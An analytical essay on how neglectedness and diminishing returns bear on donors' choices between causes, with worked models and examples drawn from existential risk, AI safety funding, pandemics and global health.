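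A more general formula makes marginal value proportional to 1/S^η, where η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and follow a square root when η is 0.5. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows how η depends on the opportunities available. If there are a few excellent ways to spend money and very many that are slightly worse, the value of the next opportunity falls slowly as funding grows, so η is low. According to the same essay, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's recommendations in 2021, though it tends to assume logarithmic returns for grantmaking by default.

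| Pattern of returns | Marginal value after 10 times the funding | After 100 times | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375, used for GiveWell's recommendations | 42% | 18% | 7.5% |
| η = 0.5, square root | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| η = 1, logarithmic | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Most work on existential risk is recent, so the logarithmic row may overstate how quickly the value of the next dollar falls. But nobody has measured η for this work, and a donor who uses GiveWell's figure assumes that AI safety has as many projects of nearly equal value as global health does.

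### Annual or cumulative spending

The formula doesn't specify whether "resources" means this year's budget or everything spent so far. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending, whereas the *S* in *k*/*S* and the $1 billion in the fusion-style example are cumulative totals. Annual and cumulative measures can rank fields differently. Suppose two fields each receive $100 million this year. If spending has long grown by 5% a year in one and 50% a year in the other, their cumulative totals are about $2.1 billion and $300 million. 80,000 Hours would give them the same neglectedness score, but on a cumulative measure the faster-growing field is seven times as neglected.

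Cumulative spending is a better guide to the value of the next dollar than annual spending when results last. Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they don't need to find it again, so the value of further funding depends on how many are left to find. When the work has to be repeated, annual spending is more informative. Mosquito nets wear out, and monitoring for new diseases protects people only while it continues.

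Research produces lasting results, which suggests using the cumulative figure, but the fact that other people will keep working on the problem complicates this. If they would solve it eventually, an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, models this case. If everybody else spends $5 billion a year, an extra $5 billion brings the solution forward by about a year, or by less if budgets have grown by the time it arrives. His simplest formula is

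*value per dollar = p × B / (R × ln(y/z))*

Here *R* is annual spending, *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. As a rough illustration, Cotton-Barratt supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that fusion power would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown 100-fold. This gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for each dollar. If annual spending were ten times as high and the other inputs stayed the same, the benefit per dollar would be about $2.20.

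The formula can also describe a danger that might strike in any year. If a permanent safeguard would remove an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, having it a year sooner is worth 1 in 10,000 of the value of the future. The formula fits less well if the danger comes at a particular moment, such as the launch of a powerful AI. Safety research that finishes a year after the launch is worth nothing, and speeding up research adds little if it would have finished in time anyway. In this case, the total work done by the launch matters, including work that nobody has paid for yet.

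Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders will not change their plans in response to the extra dollar, which is often untrue.

### When funding decides the ranking

For an existential risk, scale is the value of the future multiplied by the probability that this risk will destroy it. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is

*V × r × t / S*

where *V* is the value of the future, *r* is the probability of the catastrophe, *t* is tractability and *S* is current spending. If a donor is choosing between two risks to the same future, *V* appears on both sides and cancels. *A critique of The Precipice* makes the same point about probabilities: all existential risks have a similar downside, so the relative value of eliminating them is roughly the ratio of their probabilities.

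Suppose that risk A has a 1% chance of destroying humanity and receives $1 billion a year, while risk B has a 0.2% chance and receives $40 million. Suppose also that doubling either budget would remove 1% of the risk it addresses. For A, an extra $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10 million for each $1 million. For B, an extra $40 million would lower it by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 2 million for each $1 million.

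An extra dollar does five times as much good when spent on B, although A is five times as likely to kill everyone. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, $1 million saves an expected 10 million lives when spent on A and 50 million when spent on B. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, both numbers are ten billion times larger and B is still five times better, so arguments about settling the galaxy don't help with this choice. B's lead is not very secure, because a factor of five is only 1.4 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, and somebody who thought B ten times less tractable would favour A.

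Ord relies on similar reasoning in *The Precipice*. His Principle of Proportionality is that, when risks are equally tractable or we cannot tell which is more tractable, the ideal global portfolio divides money in proportion to how much each risk contributes to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he does not justify the principle. But it follows from logarithmic returns. If *V* and *t* are the same for every risk, the next dollar is equally valuable for every risk when *S* is proportional to *r*. In the example, A should have five times as much money as B, but it has 25 times as much.

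The critique also faults Ord for barely trying to estimate tractability. It argues that AI risk may be much less tractable than engineered disease, because researchers understand AI risk poorly, while the remaining obstacles in biosecurity are mostly engineering and policy problems. This difference matters much more if it means money might not solve the problem at all than if it means a solution would cost more. In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability is *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), and the logarithm makes it insensitive to cost. For the same chance of success, a problem that needs 10,000 times the spending so far is half as tractable as one that needs 100 times. But lowering *p*, the chance of success, from 50% to 5% makes the problem a tenth as tractable, which would cancel the advantage of having a tenth of the funding.

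The value of the future cancels only approximately when comparing work on different existential risks. If there is a 50% chance that AI will destroy humanity whatever happens with pandemics, preventing a fatal pandemic preserves half as much expected value as it would without the AI risk. The catastrophes may also differ in how bad they are, since a permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction.

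*V* does not cancel out when existential risk reduction is compared with a near-term cause such as malaria nets. With logarithmic returns, a tenfold increase in AI safety funding would reduce the value of the next dollar to a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply.

| Assumption about the future | AI safety compared with nets, before | After ten times the funding |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ expected lives | 40 trillion times as good | 4 trillion times |
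| 10¹⁴ expected lives | 4,000 times | 400 times |
| 20% risk of extinction in every century | 2 times | 0.2 times |

The extra funding reverses the ranking only in the last row, where nets go from half as good as AI safety to five times as good. In the other two rows, the donor's choice depends on their beliefs about the future, and a tenfold error in the funding figures would not change it. If the donor were comparing AI safety with pandemic prevention, tenfold growth in AI safety funding would multiply pandemic prevention's value relative to AI safety by ten in all three rows.

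### Estimating the next dollar directly

John Halstead, writing for the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, argued that the three-factor formula is less useful than it looks. People use it when they cannot estimate how much good an extra dollar would do, but scoring solvability requires knowing how much of the problem a doubling of resources would solve. Anyone who knows that, along with the problem's scale and current budget, can already work out the value of extra money without a separate score for neglectedness.

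Halstead proposed defining tractability as the percentage of the problem solved per extra dollar. Neglectedness is then one of several factors that affect tractability, along with political opposition, incentives to solve the problem and how much coordination it needs. He pictures a curve of good done against resources. Scale is the curve's maximum height, current funding determines our position along the curve, and the other factors determine its shape.

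A donor using this version would first compare each problem's ratio of scale to current funding, then ask whether the other factors differ enough to reverse the order. In the example of the two risks, the first step favours B by a factor of five, so the donor would then ask whether B faces enough opposition to outweigh that. This method often leaves the ranking unclear, which Halstead thinks is appropriate when we know so little.

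For important decisions, he prefers to estimate the marginal cost-effectiveness of particular work directly, which saves time and does not assume that returns diminish. As an example, he gives an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett, who did not need to know how neglected economics was. Employing every economist in the world for 50 years might cost $300 billion, and China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output. If economics only made that change 4 percentage points more likely, it was worth $560 billion, or about $1.87 for each dollar spent. A well-studied programme of direct help for poor households returned about $1.72.

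However, his calculation gives an average over 50 years, and a donor needs to know what one more economist would add. As with the asteroid survey, the next dollar may achieve far less than the average one did. A direct estimate therefore has to account for existing funding, as GiveWell did by counting only the nets that would not otherwise reach anyone.

Large funders already work in roughly the way Halstead recommends. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes staff comparing each possible grant's expected benefits with its costs. 80,000 Hours agrees that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is sensible when the data exist, and offers its own method for political campaigns, original research and fields with no well-studied projects. Much of the work on existential risk falls into these categories. A donor may find it almost impossible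 to estimate what $1,000 would do for AI safety, but may be able to guess roughly what doubling the whole field would do. The three-factor formula then converts that guess into a value per dollar, which is no more reliable than the guess itself.

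## When existing funding is a poor guide

If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of another's funding, provided that the two are equally important and tractable. Donors rarely know whether they are. A field often has little funding for a reason, and that reason may also make the work less valuable.

### When other funders are well informed

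Suppose a donor considers two existential risks equally important and tractable. Risk A receives $100 million a year and risk B receives $10 million, so B looks ten times better. But suppose all the other funders share the donor's values and know more about both risks. If a dollar did more good on B, they would already have moved money there from A, and kept going until the next dollar did equal good on either. The donor could then learn nothing from the difference in funding. Causes with no funding would be the worst choice, because these funders would leave a cause unfunded only if its first dollar did less good than a dollar elsewhere.

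A simple model covers both this extreme case and milder ones:

*value of the next dollar = (a + u) / S*

Here *S* is existing spending, *a* is the donor's estimate of importance and tractability combined, and *u* is what that estimate misses, which may be positive or negative. If other people choose causes for reasons unrelated to *u*, the donor can treat *u* as zero on average, and B keeps its tenfold advantage. If they know *u* and act on it, they spend more where *u* is high, so a low *S* is evidence that *u* is negative. If they know everything and share the donor's values, *S* is proportional to *a* + *u*, and the next dollar does the same good in every funded cause.

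Most real cases lie in between. Suppose B's low funding is equally likely to be an accident or to reflect sound knowledge that B is only a tenth as promising as A. The next dollar then does either ten times as much good on B as on A or the same amount, which averages 5.5 times as much.

The problem is most serious for a small donor who follows larger ones with similar aims. If an AI safety group has no funding because several specialist grantmakers read and rejected its proposal, the group is neglected, but probably for a good reason. If nobody has read the proposal, the lack of funding is much weaker evidence against the group. A donor can often find out which is true by asking.

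Complete equalisation is unlikely, though. Lehr finds large differences between firms in the measured return on research and development, although companies have a strong motive to put research money where it earns most and can see their profits. The spread is 45% wider than for returns on capital, and the differences persist, with a correlation of around 0.9 from one year to the next. Funders of existential risk work have probably left larger gaps, because they have no profits to guide them and may never learn whether a grant helped. But a newcomer may not be able to tell which gaps are worth filling.

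### When other funders have different values

A more promising approach is to look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work does, such as a difference in values. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that if you care about some outcome K times as much as society does, then, other things being equal, money spent on it should do about K times as much good by your standards as money spent elsewhere.

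Suppose society values a new park as much as freeing ten hens from cages, whereas you value the park as much as freeing one hen. If society spends its money sensibly by its own standards, a park will cost as much as freeing ten hens. You consider freeing ten hens as good as ten parks, so K is 10.

K could be enormous for existential risk, since counting future generations can raise the estimated loss from extinction by a factor of more than 60,000. But as 80,000 Hours points out, K depends on how a donor's values differ from those of the marginal funder, the one who cares least about the cause and still thinks it worth funding. If a health ministry buys protective equipment until the next mask is barely worth its price to people alive today, a donor who also counts future generations may get a very large return by buying more. If the only funders of some branch of AI safety already count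 future generations, K is close to one and the reasoning about informed funders applies again.

The argument also works only for projects that society almost funds. A ministry that nearly bought more masks has in effect judged them almost worth buying by its own standards. A plan that no ministry would consider might be excellent, but without a similar judgement, the difference in values gives no reason to think so. 80,000 Hours was itself unsure how much weight the argument deserved.

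The cause of neglect also affects what a donor should pay for. People may neglect a risk because they reason badly about unlikely disasters, or because they care little about distant generations. Bad reasoning is easier to correct than indifference, and funding tends to grow once a threat becomes visible, as it did for climate change and AI. An early campaign for public attention may therefore do more than years of direct funding. Work that benefits only distant generations may always depend on the few donors who care about them.

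### Counting the wrong money

Some causes look neglected only because of how people count. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (Lizka, 2025) describes common mistakes in rough calculations with the three-factor formula. One is to define a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when adding up its funding. Somebody might count all the benefits of wiser governments but only the salaries of people whose job title is "improving institutional decision-making". Donors also overlook work in unfamiliar countries or professions, approaches that people tried and abandoned years ago, and money that is likely to arrive later.

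A problem can even score highly just because of how its boundaries are drawn. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. Few problems seem that hard, so Kwa argues that tractability usually varies by no more than a factor of about 100.

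Lizka shows how this rule can go wrong, using the example of a project to vaccinate 100 people. If we redefine the project to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach, the problem becomes about 1,000 times as important, while its funding hardly changes. If we then assume that its tractability has fallen by a factor of at most 100, the project looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar will still vaccinate the same people. Someone who defines "preparing for advanced AI" to include the ideal use of every galaxy risks the same mistake.

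Defining a problem narrowly can also reveal good opportunities within crowded fields. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Coefficient Giving's science programme found and supported work on protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. Lizka suggests that someone who thinks nuclear risk is well funded, but preparation for a nuclear winter is not, should assess the preparation as a separate problem. Its importance must then include only the harm it could prevent.

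### Problems that pay off only when finished

Some work is worth almost nothing until it is complete. A vaccine that fails its final trial protects nobody, and a method for aligning AI that works in all but the most dangerous situations might not prevent a catastrophe. If such a project needs $100 million, the first million and the last are equally necessary, so diminishing returns may seem not to apply and earlier funding may seem irrelevant.

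A project may deliver its value all at once even though its chance of success rises gradually with spending. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) compares building a railway with proving Fermat's last theorem. Half of either is nearly worthless, but engineers know roughly what a railway will cost, whereas Fermat could not have known whether a proof would take six months or three centuries.

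When a project's total cost is known, low existing funding can mean that a further gift will achieve little. If a tunnel costs $100 million and other people have given $90 million, the next $10 million completes it. If they have given $20 million and will give no more, the same gift leaves an unfinished tunnel that nobody can use.

When the cost is very uncertain, every dollar adds some chance of success, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, but nobody can expect to give the decisive one. Suppose that the best guess for solving AI alignment is $12 billion, that others will spend $10 billion by the time a solution is needed, and that a campaign could add $5 billion. Somebody who trusted the best guess would conclude that the campaign makes the whole difference between failure and success. But if the true cost could be anywhere from $1.2 billion to $120 billion, with every doubling in that range equally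 likely, the campaign raises the chance of success by only

*ln(15/10) / ln(120/1.2) = 8.8 percentage points.*

A range 100 times wider would halve the gain. finm recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that you will probably not make the difference, but the small chance that you will may be well worth the effort.

In a reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt points out that relying on a best guess of a problem's cost can also make work look worse than it is. If the best guess were $30 billion, the campaign would seem pointless, since it would bring total spending to only $15 billion. But if the cost could be anywhere from $3 billion to $300 billion, the campaign still adds 8.8 percentage points to the chance of success.

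Returns diminish in both examples only because the cost is so uncertain. Suppose instead that the median cost is $10 billion and that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, the chance that the next dollar completes the work, judged in advance, rises until spending reaches about $6.2 billion. Up to that point, the next dollar is better spent on work that already has more funding. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the chance peaks at only $50 million, so returns diminish almost from the start. Alignment research is much closer to the second case, while stockpiling vaccine for a known disease is closer to the first.

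Many projects combine a repetitive part of known cost with a part of unknown difficulty, a case Cotton-Barratt considers. If a new vaccine needs a $1 billion factory whatever the research costs, the first $1 billion cannot be enough, and ordinary diminishing returns may begin only well beyond that amount.

Past failure is also hard to interpret. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who has to both think of approaches and work on them. A failure may mean that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad. If a field has spent $1 billion on a single approach, a donor with a different one may therefore have better prospects than one would expect from the total.

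### Set-up costs and increasing returns

The first money in a field may achieve less than the money that follows. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) drew this lesson from studying the treatment of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He had seen it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on these problems, but came to think it was also a disadvantage, because newcomers have no earlier research to build on, nobody to train their staff, and potential supporters who have never heard of the issue.

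The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point about existential risk in an interview quoted in the comments on that essay. When people suggest working on war between great powers, others often agree that it matters but cannot think what to do. MacAskill explained that returns follow an S-curve, increasing while people work out where they can contribute and diminishing later. AI safety had already been through that early stage, and he saw this as a reason to continue with it even if war was equally important. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, suggests that the first $10,000 in most causes probably goes on organising, setting priorities and projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

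As an illustration, suppose that after *S* million dollars the share of a problem solved is *S*² / (*S*² + 50²).

| Spent so far | Share solved so far | Added by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.04% | 0.12 points |
| $10 million | 3.8% | 0.8 points |
| $30 million | 26% | 1.3 points |
| $150 million | 90% | 0.12 points |
| $500 million | 99% | 0.004 points |

The next million does as much good in a field that already has $150 million as in one that has $1 million, although the field with $1 million is 150 times as neglected. A donor who gave $30 million to the new field would solve over a quarter of the problem, but a donor with only $1 million would achieve little unless the gift persuaded others to follow. Small donors who each choose a different untouched cause could therefore all spend their money on set-up costs.

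saulius calls this only a minor argument against new causes, because trying one also reveals how promising it is. Set-up costs are smaller if skills carry over from a related field, as public health expertise does to extinction-level pandemics. They may also be small compared with the grants under discussion. If the difficult phase ends after a few million dollars, it is irrelevant to a choice between fields that receive $40 million and $1 billion.

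Politics has thresholds at any scale. Suppose a bill to regulate dangerous pathogen research needs 50 votes, and forecasts of the count have a standard deviation of four votes. If the forecast is 40, winning over one more legislator raises the chance of passing by about 0.6 percentage points. If it is 48, the gain is about 9 points. Campaigners who raised the forecast from 40 to 48 would therefore have made the next vote about 15 times as valuable. Once the bill is safe, however, another vote adds almost nothing.

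Feng argues that S-curves are typical of whole fields, because later work benefits from shared infrastructure, experience and wider adoption. An AI safety standard, for example, becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. Feng also cites solar energy, where deployment lowers costs and encourages further deployment. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, was $386 billion in the first half of 2025. The benefits may well grow faster than the investment, but that doesn't make a donor's extra million more useful there than in a field where it would double the budget.

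A movement that grows through recruitment doesn't necessarily have increasing returns. If every new member brings in one more, recruitment is worth twice as much as it first appears, but it isn't worth more in a large movement than in a small one. Returns increase only if recruiting gets cheaper as the movement grows, perhaps because more people have heard of it.

The evidence that returns usually diminish is weaker than people sometimes suggest. The standard example from research is computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so returns have diminished if we measure progress in percentages. But each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors as it did then, so the number added per researcher each year has risen about 58,000-fold. Neither measure is obviously right for research that aims to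 lower the probability of a catastrophe.

Lobbying seems to work best on issues that get little public attention, and some studies find that political advertising has an effect in primaries and local elections but none in general elections. These findings fit the idea that spending achieves less in crowded contests. However, they compare different issues and elections, so they do not establish that the second dollar spent on a given campaign does less than the first.

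A better reason to expect returns to diminish eventually is that the good a field can do is limited. If lives could always be saved for $100 each, $1 trillion would save 10 billion people, more than are alive. Likewise, a risk cannot fall below zero, so increasing returns must end somewhere. In an ordinary market, a firm with increasing returns has an incentive to expand until they run out. A charity may be unable to do the same, because donors may not notice that its results improve with size. Some fields could therefore stay at a scale where more money would make each dollar more effective.

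*Replace Neglectedness* points out that reducing existential risk raises the expected number of future lives, which makes reducing the remaining risk more valuable.

The effect could be much larger if the work lowers risk permanently. In Thorstad's model, a constant risk of *r* per century makes survival worth 1/*r* centuries. If every doubling of spending permanently halved *r*, it would also double the value of survival, and the next dollar would do the same good however much people had already spent. That is very optimistic. If every doubling instead reduced *r* by a tenth, ten times the funding would cut the value of the next dollar to 14% of what it was, close to the 10% that logarithmic returns imply.

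### Money, people and personal fit

A field can have plenty of money and too few people who know how to use it. Suppose that research output is the square root of money times people:

*Q = √(M × P)*

With 400 researchers and $100 million for computing and other costs, output is 200 units. Another researcher would add 0.25 units, and another $1 million would add one. If funding rises to $400 million and no new researchers join, output doubles, and another researcher or another $1 million would each add 0.5 units.

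An extra researcher was worth the same as an extra $250,000 before the increase and is worth the same as an extra $1 million after it. The field has become a worse place to give and, compared with giving, a better place to work. Whether it has also become a better place to work than other fields depends on how valuable the extra output is. If every unit of output is equally valuable, an extra researcher does twice as much good as before. If the value of output is logarithmic, an extra researcher does as much good as before, because they add twice as much output but each unit is worth half as much.

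A shortage of skilled people need not last, since money can pay for training. But Feng notes that money can move between fields quickly, while people take time to develop the right skills. During a funding boom, a donor might therefore do more good by paying for training or new managers than by adding to the research budget.

Better ideas can also raise the value of everything else in a field. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* compares them to technology in economics, which makes existing workers and capital more productive. A method of choosing projects that made research 1% more productive would be worth about $10 million a year to a field that spends $1 billion a year, but $100,000 to one that spends $10 million. This assumes that returns have not diminished. If returns are logarithmic, the gain is the same in both fields, so even then somebody with such a method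 has no reason to avoid the crowded one.

80,000 Hours also says that the most pressing problem may not be the best one for a particular person, because people differ in talents, experience and temperament. In its framework, personal fit can change the value of working on a problem by up to a factor of 100. MacAskill said that he could not contribute to research on biological risks and had no background in machine learning, whereas work on climate change or great power war could use a wider range of people. A virologist who would be 20 times as productive in pandemic prevention as in AI safety should choose pandemic prevention unless a typical researcher does more than 20 times as much good in AI safety. Funding figures are seldom enough to establish such a large difference with any confidence.

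### Before giving to a neglected cause

A donor who finds a cause with little funding should ask why the work is underfunded, which input is scarce, and what the next project would achieve. For example, someone with $1 million who is thinking about ways to feed people during a nuclear winter should ask these questions.

Governments may ignore the problem because most of the people who would be saved live in other countries. That would be encouraging for a donor, since it has nothing to do with whether the work is useful. The lack of funding would be more worrying if specialist funders had examined the available projects and found that none was likely to produce enough food. The donor should ask those funders what they found, and should also check whether agriculture or disaster relief agencies already fund the same work under another name.

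If experienced researchers are ready to start and lack only salaries, the field needs money. If nobody can lead the work, the same money might be better spent on finding and training someone, or on a field that already has a capable team.

The donor then has to describe what the money would buy, such as a trial of a food that grows without sunlight, and who would use the results. Lizka recommends a similar check on any estimate, which is to picture where the effort would go if the field's resources doubled. A donor who cannot do this is only guessing at tractability, and a low budget does not make up for that. Otherwise, the donor can compare the project's effect on existential risk directly with the alternatives. For example, Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for AI safety implies that each $1 million reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million.

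## How much spending would end the priority

In a footnote to their paper, Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial to the argument". They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world output already went to the best work for the far future. They claim only that current spending is clearly far below the best level.

If reducing existential risk stopped being the best use of money once spending reached $10 billion a year, a few large donors could end the priority by themselves. If it remained the best use until spending reached $10 trillion a year, roughly 10% of world output, it would be a reason to reorganise the world economy.

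### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, name the two ends of this range. On resources, minimal longtermism calls for a fairly modest shift, perhaps less than 2% of world output. After that, another dollar for the far future might do no more good than a dollar for people alive now. Expansive longtermism holds that the far future would still take priority for decades, even if more than half of world output already went to it.

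The usual argument supports only the minimal view. Greaves and MacAskill's figures apply to spending at or near its present level and don't show how quickly each additional dollar would do less good. Someone could accept them all and still think 2% of world output would be enough. Greaves and Tarsney do not reject the expansive view, but they consider the arguments for it much more speculative.

### The best budget for the world

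*Prioritising existential risk reduction* uses a model to illustrate the problem. In it, the world can spend money on only two things, present consumption and existential risk reduction. Both have logarithmic returns, so a tenfold increase in spending on either one cuts the value of the next dollar spent on it to a tenth. Risk reduction currently gets 0.001% of world output, or about $1 billion a year. Let *B* be the good done by the next dollar spent on risk reduction, divided by the good that dollar would do if given to somebody living on $500 a year.

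Call the share of output that goes to risk reduction *m* and the share that goes to consumption *c*. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth *k/m* in the first use and *a/c* in the second, where *k* and *a* are constants. Giving everybody in the world $500 a year would take about 4% of output, so a transfer to a very poor person today is worth *a*/0.04. The next dollar for risk reduction is worth *B* times as much:

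*k/0.00001 = B × a/0.04, so k/a = B/4,000*

The budget is at its best when the next dollar does equal good in either use. That happens when *k/m = a/c*, which gives

*m/c = B/4,000*

The two shares add up to 1, so the best share for risk reduction is *B*/(4,000 + *B*).

If the lead is 10, the world should spend about 0.25% of its output on risk reduction, or $250 billion a year. The share rises to 20% if the lead is 1,000, and to 71% if it is 10,000, which leaves about $3,570 a year for each person to live on. Greaves and Tarsney's impression is that some longtermists put the lead at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, so assuming logarithmic returns does little by itself to narrow down how much the world should spend.

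If we treat malaria nets and cash transfers as equally good, the leads over nets from earlier sections give an even wider range of best shares. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, AI safety has a lead of two and the best share is 0.05%. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives gives a lead of 4,000 and a share of 50%. Their main estimate gives a lead of 40 trillion, and the model would then leave all of humanity about $10,000 a year to share. The model fails at that point because people need food to be able to work.

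The 4,000 in the formula is 4% divided by 0.001%, so it depends on current spending. If the field already received $10 billion a year and the next dollar still had a lead of 10, the best share would be 2.4% instead of 0.25%.

### When one donor should stop

The rule is simpler for a single donor because the benchmark stays fixed. However much the donor gives to risk reduction, there will still be people living on $500 a year. With logarithmic returns, a lead of *B* then disappears when funding has grown *B*-fold. Starting from $1 billion a year, a lead of 10 lasts until funding reaches $10 billion, a lead of 1,000 until it reaches $1 trillion, and a lead of 10,000 until it reaches $10 trillion.

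The last figure is the 10% of world output in Greaves and MacAskill's footnote, so their question can be answered for each of their estimates. A lead of 4,000 would disappear at $4 trillion, so nets would be the better choice well before spending reached 10% of output. A lead of 40 trillion would still be 4 billion at 10%. Strong longtermism would fail somewhat earlier than the priority, because it requires the far-future benefits to be many times larger. If "many times" means at least ten, a lead of 4,000 falls short once funding passes $400 billion.

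With a lead of 10, the donor should stop at $10 billion, but the optimum in the model of the whole world is $250 billion because consumption is also shared equally in that model. Everybody ends up with nearly $12,500 a year, 25 times $500, so another dollar of consumption does only a twenty-fifth as much good as a transfer to the very poor does now. Risk reduction can then absorb 25 times as much money before another dollar spent on it does no more good than another dollar of consumption. The lower figure is the right one for a donor while extreme poverty persists.

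### If returns diminish faster

Greaves and Tarsney say that the case for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive, and such returns cannot continue for ever. If each doubling of spending removed 10% of the original risk, ten doublings would remove all of it. Those doublings would raise funding from $1 billion to about $1 trillion, or 1% of world output, and spending the other 70% would not reduce the risk any further.

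In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley give a reason to expect a faster decline. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and an early-warning system that detects new pathogens in waste water might halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved the total risk.

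The general formula from earlier, in which the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/S^η, shows how much this could matter. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and diminish faster when it is higher. With this formula, the donor's lead disappears once funding has grown by a factor of *B*^(1/η). The table assumes that funding starts at $1 billion a year and that returns to consumption are still logarithmic.

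| Lead today | Best share of world output, η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | One donor stops at, η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.016% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.18% | 0.05% | $100 billion | $22 billion | $10 billion |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.85% | 0.16% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $32 billion |
| 10,000 | 71% | 3.9% | 0.5% | $10 trillion | $460 billion | $100 billion |

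If η is 2, even a lead of 10,000 supports only minimal longtermism. But if returns grow with the square root of spending (η = 0.5), a lead of only 10 would justify spending 30% of world output.

Even an astronomical lead can run out. Suppose that every $50 billion halves the remaining risk, as in the example of the two pandemic measures. Each halving also halves the value of the next dollar. A lead of 10 is then gone after $170 billion, a lead of 10,000 after $660 billion, and a lead of 40 trillion after 45 halvings, or $2.3 trillion. The forty-fifth halving would probably cost more than the first, so the true total would probably be higher. If returns were logarithmic instead, spending all of world output would not come close to eliminating a lead of 40 trillion. A donor who thinks that no amount of funding could end the priority is therefore relying on an assumption about how quickly returns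 diminish, as well as on the size of the future.

### What present people would pay for

Governments regularly put a price on small reductions in people's risk of death. Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method for doing this to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people.

They start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

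Their proposed programme includes vaccines and protective equipment, the early-warning system for pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed five billion people out of nine billion would kill five in nine Americans, so among 330 million people the programme saves about 181,500 lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and reduce the benefits by 7% a year for ten years:

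*181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion*

The programme passes the test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With less cautious inputs (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, but the programme would break even at 0.062 points, or about 1 chance in 1,600 of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because they could be justified by the risk of an ordinary pandemic alone. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect these measures to cost.

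This method also shows when to stop increasing spending. On the cautious inputs, the United States should pay up to about $65 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for AI safety implies a cost of $10 billion for the same reduction. If the danger comes within the next decade and returns are logarithmic, spending could grow about sixfold before further reductions cost more than the $65 billion limit.

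A donor who counts distant lives might still want to keep funding risk reduction. If $65 billion reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points and the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, each life saved costs about $6.50, some 600 times better than bed nets. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, each life costs about $13,000, and nets are three times better. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that prioritised the far future, because the best projects pass a cost-benefit test and make the remaining ones less useful. That is plausible, but the remaining projects would have to be hundreds of times worse before a donor who accepts the restricted estimate should prefer nets.

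### How much for AI alone?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its GDP the United States should spend on the risk from AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

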